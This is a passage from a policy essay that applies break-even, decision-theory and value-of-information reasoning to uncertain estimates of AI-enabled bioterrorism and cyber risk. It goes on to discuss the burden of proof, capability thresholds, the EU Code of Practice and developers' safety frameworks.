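This is 25 times higher than before and well inside the forecasters' range. The survey question also covers larger outbreaks, so the average loss would be higher and the true break-even probability lower. How much lower depends on the average death toll, which this kind of forecast doesn't include. An organizer who wants to use such a forecast in a cost-benefit analysis should also ask forecasters to estimate the average toll.

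The forecast and A also have to cover the same causes. The forecasts included laboratory accidents, which A might not prevent. If accidents made up half of the risk and A prevented none of them, A would remove 10% of the total risk instead of 20%, and its break-even probability would double to 0.25%.

The probability should also reflect the safeguards that will be in place. Righetti's interval assumes no new ones. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought a package of safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If such a package were already in place and reduced Righetti's figures by the same proportion, his interval would fall to about 0.05–4%. A would still pass easily, but B would be harder to justify.

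### Four rules for an undecided case

Economists and decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases like B.

**Expected value** averages the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. According to Stewart and Mueller, governments usually follow this rule because they can absorb losses that would ruin an individual, and the US Office of Management and Budget requires it for cost-benefit analysis. When the probability is itself uncertain, the rule uses its mean. Righetti's 1.05% is a median, and if his uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is about 2.6%. B loses $37 billion a year at the median but gains $57 billion at the mean, so an official who used the median would wrongly reject it.

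**Maxmin expected utility**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, is a rule for people who can't settle on one set of probabilities. They work out each option's worst expected result across all the probabilities they find credible, then choose the option whose worst result is least bad. For B, the worst case is a probability of 12.75%. Acting then costs $1,885 billion ($100 billion plus $1,785 billion in remaining expected losses) and not acting costs $2,550 billion, so B is the better choice under this rule.

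**Minimax regret** compares each choice with the best one the government could have made had it known the probability. If it adopts B and the probability is 0.15%, its regret is the $91 billion it wasted. If it rejects B and the probability is 12.75%, its regret is the $665 billion it failed to save. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again adopting B.

These two rules disagree if B costs $400 billion. Maxmin still favours acting, because the worst-case cost is $2,185 billion with the measure and $2,550 billion without it. Minimax regret now favours not acting, because the largest regret is $391 billion from acting and $365 billion from not acting.

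For a yes-or-no choice like this one, each rule amounts to choosing one probability and acting as if it were true.

| Rule | Probability it acts on | Most it would pay to remove 30% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if the measure pays throughout the interval | 0.15% | $9 billion |
| Expected value | 2.6% | $157 billion |
| Minimax regret | 6.45% | $387 billion |
| Maxmin expected utility | 12.75% | $765 billion |

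Minimax regret uses the midpoint of the interval, and maxmin uses the top. Both rules still require a good estimate because they depend heavily on the top of the interval. If the top were half as high, the maximum spending justified under either rule would also fall by about half. An analyst could raise both maximums without new evidence by reporting a 95% interval instead of a 90% one.

Another oddity of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose B costs $400 billion and a third measure costs $600 billion and removes half the risk. The largest regrets are now $675 billion for doing nothing, $391 billion for B and $585 billion for the new measure. The choice switches from doing nothing to B, although the only change is the addition of an option that isn't chosen.

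In **robust decision making**, a method Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts test a policy under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for a version that fails less often, rather than seeking a single answer from a fixed list of options. The table applies this approach on a small scale to B, at its original cost of $100 billion, by showing the break-even probability for different average death tolls and levels of effectiveness.

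| Share of risk removed | 400,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 4.5 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Only the 31% figure lies outside Righetti's interval, so B remains undecided in eight of the nine cases. If the same table were made for A, every figure would be below 0.07%, and A would pass in all nine cases.

The next step would be to redesign B. A government might spend $2 billion a year preparing the restrictions and impose them only if new evidence pointed to a high risk. If the true probability were 0.15%, it would waste about $2 billion a year instead of $91 billion. But the evidence might arrive too late, and if the true probability were 12.75%, each year without B would cost $665 billion in expected losses.

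### What better information is worth

The value of information is how much a decision-maker's expected result would improve if she knew more before choosing. Suppose the annual probability is equally likely to be 0.3% or 6%. The mean is 3.15%, so B has an expected net benefit of $89 billion a year, and a government that had to choose now would adopt it.

If the government could find out which probability was right, it would adopt B at 6%, for a net benefit of $260 billion, and reject it at 0.3%, avoiding a loss of $82 billion. The expected net benefit would be half of $260 billion, or $130 billion, compared with $89 billion from adopting B without knowing. Knowing the probability is therefore worth $41 billion a year for B. It would be worth nothing for A, because A pays for itself at both probabilities.

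No study would be perfectly reliable. If one identified the correct figure 80% of the time, a result of 0.3% would lower the mean to 1.44%, just below B's break-even probability, and the government would reject B. The study would be worth about $7 billion a year, a sixth of the value of certainty but far more than a laboratory trial costs. If it were right less than about 76% of the time, the government would adopt B whatever the result, so the study would have no value for this decision.

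The government would learn very little by waiting for events. Ten years without an epidemic would lower the mean only from 3.15% to 2.3%, which is still high enough to justify B. A laboratory trial might help sooner.

The Active Site trial shows how a result can affect a decision. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who had predicted its results most accurately. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.18% before the trial to 0.10% after they learned the results. If an outbreak would cost $0.8 trillion, A breaks even at 0.125%, so an official who relied on this group's median would have changed her mind about A. The whole panel's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would not have changed the decision. A group of 15 is too small to show whether an official should trust its median over the whole panel's.

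A government can sometimes act without waiting for a study. In the example of 0.3% or 6%, it could adopt B immediately and drop it if the research pointed to the lower figure. Waiting a year would forgo an expected $89 billion. This works only if the government can easily reverse the policy. It can lift a ban on releasing a model's weights but can't undo a release, which is a reason to postpone a release while a useful test is under way.

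### Triggers based on part of the range

Regulators can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, proposes a trigger for biological misuse that takes uncertainty into account. Experts would estimate how much an AI system improved an attacker's chance of passing each stage, and thousands of computer simulations would combine their estimates. Stricter safeguards would apply if, in at least a tenth of the simulations, the improvement in the attacker's overall chance of success exceeded a set level, such as a doubling.

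Under this rule, greater uncertainty would trigger the safeguards sooner. Suppose the median estimate is that AI multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 1.3. If the 90% interval spans a factor of four, the 90th percentile is about 2.2 and the safeguards apply. If better research narrows the interval to a factor of two without moving the median, the 90th percentile falls to about 1.7 and the safeguards no longer apply. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore have a reason to pay for research.

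The rule would also depend less on small differences between test results. Anthropic's trials found that Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores for written laboratory protocols by 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that Anthropic reported no intervals and that the difference could be noise. Under the percentile rule, even the 1.82 result would exceed the limit unless its 90% interval was narrower than about 1.6 to 2.05.

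Nobody can use the proposed trigger yet because experts haven't produced the necessary estimates. It requires evidence of improvement at the stages that currently stop most attackers, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent. The paper describes the trigger as a specification for a future rule.

For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the lower end of the range instead. An AI system repeatedly attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and stricter safeguards apply if the lower confidence bound on its success rate is above zero. The bound is meant to keep the decision from depending on a single lucky run. But with the exact method the paper specifies, the lower bound is above zero after a single success. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%. To achieve its purpose, the rule would need a higher cutoff, such as 5%,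 which would require three successes in ten attempts.

The biological trigger measures a ratio, so it can't show how much is worth spending on a safeguard. If AI exactly doubled the risk, the increase would equal the baseline, which Righetti puts between 0.02% and 1.4% a year. Any increase in that range would justify a safeguard that cost as much as A and removed 20% of the increase. A safeguard that cost as much as B and removed 30% would need an increase of at least 1.7 percentage points, so a doubling wouldn't justify it.

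### Pascal's wager and policies that help anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in AI as Normal Technology about combining a doubtful probability with an enormous loss. They compare the result to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Some people think human extinction would be almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, preventing extinction should always come first, however unlikely it is.

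The break-even formula has the same problem. If the event killed all 8 billion people alive, the loss at $8 million each would be $64,000 trillion, and B would break even at about 1 in 190,000 a year. Counting a million future people for every person alive today would lower that to about 1 in 190 billion. No evidence could show that the true probability was below that threshold, so almost any measure that might help would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic conclusions don't require infinite values. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development.

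The case for A doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities, because Righetti's median is about 200 times A's break-even probability. It doesn't depend on the most extreme epidemics either. Without them, the average toll could be as low as 400,000 deaths, and A would still break even at a probability of about 0.03%. The objection is stronger against B, which, with that average toll, would break even only at about 10%.

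Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule, in AI as Normal Technology, is to choose policies that "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A side benefit K, which arises whether or not anyone attempts an attack, can be added to the formula:

p* = (C − K) ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a $200 million disease-monitoring programme saves $250 million a year by catching natural outbreaks earlier. It would be worth having even if nobody ever tried to start an epidemic. A policy like this can be justified without settling the dispute about probabilities, which is a strong practical reason to start with it.

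However, the rule is too strict as a general test because it treats the probability as zero. It would reject A if A had no side benefits, despite the 1 in 20,000 threshold. It would also reject the cockpit barriers that Stewart and Mueller studied, which have no benefit if nobody tries to hijack an airliner. The rule makes more sense for the restrictions on freedom that Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about.

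Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk, objected in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If policies should be helpful when the risk is negligible, he asked, shouldn't they also be helpful when it is high? He added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it. He concluded only that the essay hadn't made its case against restrictions, not that governments should impose them.

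Policies that reduce the risk and help even when it is negligible will pass Englander's test, because their benefits grow with the risk. His objection matters for policies that are useful in ordinary times but make attacks more likely. Suppose that encouraging the open release of advanced models is worth $50 billion a year to the economy but raises the probability of an epidemic by a twentieth. If that probability is 0.15% a year, the added risk costs $1.5 billion and the policy is worthwhile. If it is 12.75%, the added risk costs about $128 billion and the policy does net harm. The policy therefore passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test but fails Englander's. It breaks even at an annual probability of 5%, and is worthwhile below that figure rather than above it.

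Passing both tests also doesn't mean a policy is sufficient. At a probability of 12.75%, A has a net benefit of $510 billion a year but leaves 80% of the risk in place, with an expected loss of over $2 trillion. A government that adopted only measures like A would then be doing far too little.

### When the effect of a measure is in doubt

Everything so far assumes that officials know how much risk a measure would remove. If they don't, an interval for the probability of an attack may be no help. Stewart and Mueller suggest turning the calculation round when the probability is better known than the measure's effect:

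r* = C ÷ (p × L)

Even at the lowest probability in Righetti's interval, A has to remove only 0.7% of the risk to be worth its cost. B would have to remove 48% at the median probability and 4% at the highest. A therefore has plenty of room for error, but if everyone who was refused synthetic DNA could buy it from another company, A would remove none of the risk and would be a waste of money at any probability.

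Stewart and Mueller doubt that terrorists are good at adapting. They cite research that found Islamist militants in Spain and the United Kingdom to be poor planners who made many mistakes. This is somewhat reassuring about measures that take skill to get round, but less so about restrictions on a single AI model, because switching to another takes hardly any skill.

A measure could also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. For misuse, restrictions might keep useful tools from the people who develop vaccines or repair software. Suppose B either removes 30% of the risk or adds 10% to it. At a probability of 12.75%, B would have a net benefit of $665 billion in the first case and a net cost of $355 billion in the second. At 0.15%, it would have a net cost in both.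 A higher probability makes the decision more important but doesn't show which effect B has, so the government needs evidence about B more than a better forecast of attacks.

The hardest decisions are those in which either restricting AI or leaving it unrestricted could lead to catastrophe. Suppose restrictions have no direct cost and remove 30% of the risk of a deliberate epidemic, but also slow medical research, which raises the annual chance of an equally deadly natural epidemic by between 0.1 and 4 percentage points. In the most favourable case, with a 12.75% chance of an attack and a 0.1-point increase in natural risk, the restrictions save $745 billion a year. In the least favourable, with a 0.15% chance of an attack and a 4-point increase, they cost $791 billion a year.

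Under minimax regret, the government would narrowly reject the restrictions. It would accept them if the largest possible increase in natural epidemics were 3.5 percentage points instead of 4, so the decision would depend on half a point at the top of a guessed range. The government would also have no cautious option, because either choice might cause the larger disaster.

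## Whether public policy needs a defensible number

Even if a safeguard would do more good than harm at every probability in an interval, someone who has to obey it may think the whole interval is guesswork and ask what right the government has to act on it. This objection is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's critique. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A company that the government forbids to release an AI model can't opt out the way a bettor who distrusts the odds on the Kentucky Derby can, so the government owes it an explanation, which the forecaster has to provide.

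The idea is familiar in political philosophy. John Rawls, for example, argued that on fundamental questions a state should give reasons that citizens with different religions and outlooks could all accept. Narayanan and Kapoor think explanation matters most when a policy burdens people heavily, and some much more than others. They conclude that whoever calls for restrictions must justify them and answer any suspicion that the estimates are too high. They think possible underestimates would need the same scrutiny only in "some strange future world" where people used low estimates to argue for restrictions.

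### Who has to justify what

The premise is most convincing when the people who take a risk are the ones it would harm, as with mountaineers. Misuse of AI is different. If a developer releases a model's weights and a terrorist uses them to start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used the model or had any say in its release. They too could ask the government why it allowed the release. If it answered that the risk was negligible, it would be relying on a belief that reasonable people can reject, just as it would if it banned the release because the risk was 1%.

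A defender of the premise can reply that when nobody can settle the facts, the law should leave people free. Otherwise anyone could get an activity banned by describing a disaster it might cause. This is a good reason to presume freedom, but it doesn't show how much evidence should override that presumption. Liberal democracies already vary the burden of proof. A prosecutor has to prove a defendant's guilt, while a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

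The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, explains such differences by the cost of mistakes. He quotes another philosopher, Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors admit many healthy people to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If a is the harm of acting when there is no danger, and b is the harm of failing to act when there is, the probability above which acting does less harm on average is:

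Threshold = a ÷ (a + b)

If a court considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If a hospital considers a missed heart attack 99 times as bad as a needless admission, it should admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1%. The court and the hospital could use equally rough estimates and still be right to set very different thresholds.

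This is another form of break-even reasoning, and it suggests that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a policy would do if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A broad ban on open models could do a great deal of harm, so its supporters should need strong evidence. Checking who orders synthetic DNA would do little harm even if nobody ever tried to start an epidemic. But the harm has to include lost freedom as well as money. Software that scanned every private conversation with a chatbot might be a serious intrusion even if it cost each user only a few cents.

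Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They think satisfying every reasonable person is less important for a forecast when a policy's stakes are lower, as when a government prepares for economic disruption. Their premise is therefore a strong objection to a ban justified only by a survey of worried researchers, but a much weaker one to a cheap safeguard whose supporters can show how they estimated the risk.

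### Doing nothing as a choice

Price was responding to an editorial in the journal Nature that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He also argues that decision-makers cannot wait for well-founded probabilities. In risk management, the available figures are often imprecise and disputed, and experts have to derive them from qualitative judgements. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to choose whether or not they use those figures.

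His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two of those missions, or about one in 68, ended with the shuttle destroyed. NASA's engineers did not have extensive statistics, but their rough figure would have been a far better guide than management's.

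The example also supports the critics, because the official figure had false authority. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about estimates that are too high, but an unsupported low estimate like this one can also mislead a government.

Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set aside concerns about existential risk from AI. His Challenger example doesn't fully support this, because the engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas he concedes that major AI researchers are on both sides. He answers the objection from Pascal's wager by saying that people's stated probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those numbers baseless, so his answer won't persuade anyone who agrees with them.

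Even if he is right about the burden, taking a risk seriously can mean funding research or setting up an institution to assess it, and whether to restrict anything is a separate question. His argument is easier to apply to bioterrorism than to extinction, because the bioterrorism estimates have inputs that a sceptic can examine one at a time.

### Accountability

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers make it easier to hold people to those claims. She points out that they describe a risk as "negligible" and say that restricting AI would increase it, without saying by how much. She cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers differed widely in the probabilities they attached to phrases such as "highly likely" and "little chance".

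Hickman imagines two people who disagree about the chance of extinction from AI. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would then raise her estimate to one in 1,000. The other person, who gives it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the numbers show what each of them expects.

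The sceptic's figures also reveal a mistake. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would leave a one in 1,000 risk of extinction, it alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times her total of one in a million. She would have to change at least one of her figures. If she had said only that the risk was negligible but would become worrying after such an attack, nobody could have caught the inconsistency.

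Numerical forecasts are also easier to check afterwards than verbal ones. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. During those months one magazine wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It would be hard to judge how accurate either phrase was.

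This kind of accountability requires a question that gets settled, so for an engineered epidemic it mostly applies to the stages of an attack that researchers can measure. Hickman also thinks much of the value to policymakers comes from working out what would happen before a catastrophe. A forecaster who identifies the warning signs in advance has helped a government even if her overall estimate is wrong.

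### False authority and what critics would use instead

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people tend to trust a risk more once it has a number, because most numbers come from a sound method. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call optimistic.

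Misreadings like this do happen, as with Senator Lugar's survey. But Khan's case also shows why a number is useful. If she had said only that she was an optimist, listeners would have assumed she thought the danger was remote.

The critics would ask for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk, instead of a total probability. Kapoor, Narayanan and many co-authors set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what risk open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. If a chatbot's advice on a virus is no better than what a library offers, banning the chatbot achieves little.

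Comparing the risk with and without a new model is a sound way to examine uplift, and laboratory trials with and without AI follow the same logic. The comparison can't fully replace an estimate of total risk, and it can hide gradual change. If each new model adds 20% to the risk compared with the model before it, each increase looks modest, but ten releases multiply the risk by about six.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other alternative is resilience, which they advocate in their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A government prepares to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example by helping hospitals restore their computers after an attack. It can begin without agreeing on a probability, but to divide a budget between hospital computers and monitoring for new diseases, it has to judge which attack is likelier or would do more damage. Some resilience measures are also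 compulsory, and a company that must screen its customers can ask for reasons just as an AI developer can.

### What the European Code requires

European rules put the burden of proof mostly on developers. The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with biological and cyber attacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), companies that sign the code may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The preamble also appeals to the precautionary principle where scientific data don't allow a complete assessment, so a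 lack of evidence isn't automatically a reason to take no precautions with a model.

Signatories to the Code must estimate "the probability and severity of harm" using at least "state-of-the-art" methods. Jackson and colleagues write that the Code doesn't define these methods. Its glossary does define the state of the art, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but names no method that would qualify.

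The Code allows estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Its examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a combination of "unlikely" with "high" impact. Such words are as vague as the phrases that the NATO officers interpreted so differently. But companies must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties about how people would use the model, justify why its risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. A regulator could learn more from "unlikely" with these explanations than from an unexplained 0.3%.

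The Code gives numbers a larger role where forecasts are easier to check. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may use surveys, ranges or probability distributions. These estimates resemble the forecasts of AI milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor endorse.

The Code also uses marginal risk. Its rules on protecting a model from theft don't apply if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. A company comparing a new model with an older one that counts as safe may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. A regulator would have to watch for a long series of such gains.

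The Code therefore meets the demand for reasons better than the demand for numbers. But companies send their reasons to the EU's AI Office, and confidentiality rules protect much of what they send, so officials may be able to examine arguments that the public never sees.

### The judgement inside a capability threshold

For the main risks, including biological and cyber attacks, the Code requires companies to define tiers by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates but don't have to. Developers had already adopted this approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks were a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

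Setting a capability threshold still requires a judgment about how likely misuse is. A company tests whether a model can do something dangerous, and stricter safeguards apply if it can. Someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to trigger those safeguards, and that depends on how many people would use them and how much damage they would do. The threshold definitions refer to likelihood without giving a figure.

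| Company | Level | Definition | Words that stand for a likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | "could" |
| OpenAI | Critical | Could introduce unprecedented new routes to severe harm | "could" |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | May pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards | "may", "heightened" |
| Anthropic, first version | AI Safety Level | Safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable | "acceptable" |

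OpenAI's definitions come from its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's come from its own post (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests that a danger must pass before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. One test is that the danger must be "plausible", which is also a probability without a number.

Righetti's figures show that such a definition can allow very different levels of risk. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that enables an extra 10% of the world's 20 million science graduates to make a dangerous virus. If 26% of them could manage the rest of the attack, 0.06 per million tried each year and a fifth of releases spread, the added risk of an epidemic would be about 0.6% a year. If the rate of attempts were a tenth as high, the added risk would be 0.06%, but the laboratory test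 would give the same result. By choosing this threshold, the company accepts any risk below it, whether or not anyone has estimated that risk.

Safeguard requirements can be just as vague. OpenAI requires safeguards for High capability to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this standard as having almost no content, because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be enough at any level of capability.

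OpenAI's recent decisions relied on judgement as well as tests. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This describes an ability clearly enough to test, but does not estimate how many attacks would follow.

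Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. An outsider can't tell whether this is too much or too little without some estimate of the harm the monitoring prevents.

Anthropic has moved further towards numbers. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports that, it says, "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers. Earlier in February, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on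 that verdict alone.

Anthropic had also learned that a precise number can be unusable. Its first policy included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. After a year, the company reported that some of its evaluations hadn't been designed to establish this buffer and that it couldn't predict one confidently with its techniques, so it had used rough predictions.

### The missing standard

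In a September 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They found no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI, although European developers are supposed to be using it. They add that capability tests can't show whether a safeguard is proportionate to the risk.

Participants didn't settle how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but a model of an unprecedented catastrophe is meant to help people avoid the event that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes or running a trial to test one stage. A model can pass these checks and still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also warn that adding detail can give a false sense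 of accuracy. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might rise and fall together, and a model with ten inputs has 45, but most current models assume that no pair does.

It is also unclear who should build and maintain the models. Some participants wanted developers to produce at least a basic version, which independent evaluators would then challenge. An organization that advises a developer shouldn't later audit it. The group discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many modelling teams. But they noted that governments have put political pressure on the panel and that it has tended to understate the pace of warming. AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

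Publishing a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker, so participants favoured sharing the general findings widely and the sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. Citizens would then have to accept some reasons they can't inspect. Independent reviewers could make this more tolerable if they were free to publish their disagreement.

### What to require of a published estimate

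In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence clearly, not to stop publishing. They advise policymakers to ignore surveys that present only aggregate numbers. Regulators could turn this advice into a few requirements without waiting for experts to agree on a method.

An estimate should specify the number of deaths, the period, the possible causes and the safeguards it assumes. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But that rate amounts to about three accidents a year, and it isn't obvious whether a "flight" corresponds to a year of AI development or the release of one model. Anthropic had to clarify a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress because readers could take it to mean doubling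 researchers' productivity. Assumptions about safeguards matter just as much. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that a forecast of asteroid deaths might be low only because the forecaster expects someone to divert the asteroid. Canceling the diversion because of that forecast would be a mistake.

Each input should have a grade for the evidence behind it, as Righetti's inputs do. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind every assumption, so that the people maintaining a model can see which parts a new discovery affects. They think a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack should prompt a revision, even if no update is scheduled. An author who withholds an input for security reasons should say so and name someone independent who has checked it.

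A median forecast should come with the range of individual answers and a note of whether the forecasters had seen each other's answers. Disagreement about total losses doesn't always matter, though. If annual losses are $1 billion in one model and $20 billion in another, but screening DNA orders prevents more harm than monitoring chatbots in both, a government can still decide which to fund first.

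Finally, analysts should name the decision their estimate is meant to inform, because a figure that is good enough for setting priorities can be useless for another purpose. SaferAI recommends using its cyber models to set priorities. Many current models cover only some of the possible attacks, so workshop participants regarded the results as lower limits. Suppose that, according to a model that covers only ransomware, a $200 million safeguard would prevent $500 million in losses a year. The safeguard is worth buying even if the model leaves out every other kind of attack. The same model couldn't show that an AI system was safe to release, because the attacks it left out might cost far more.
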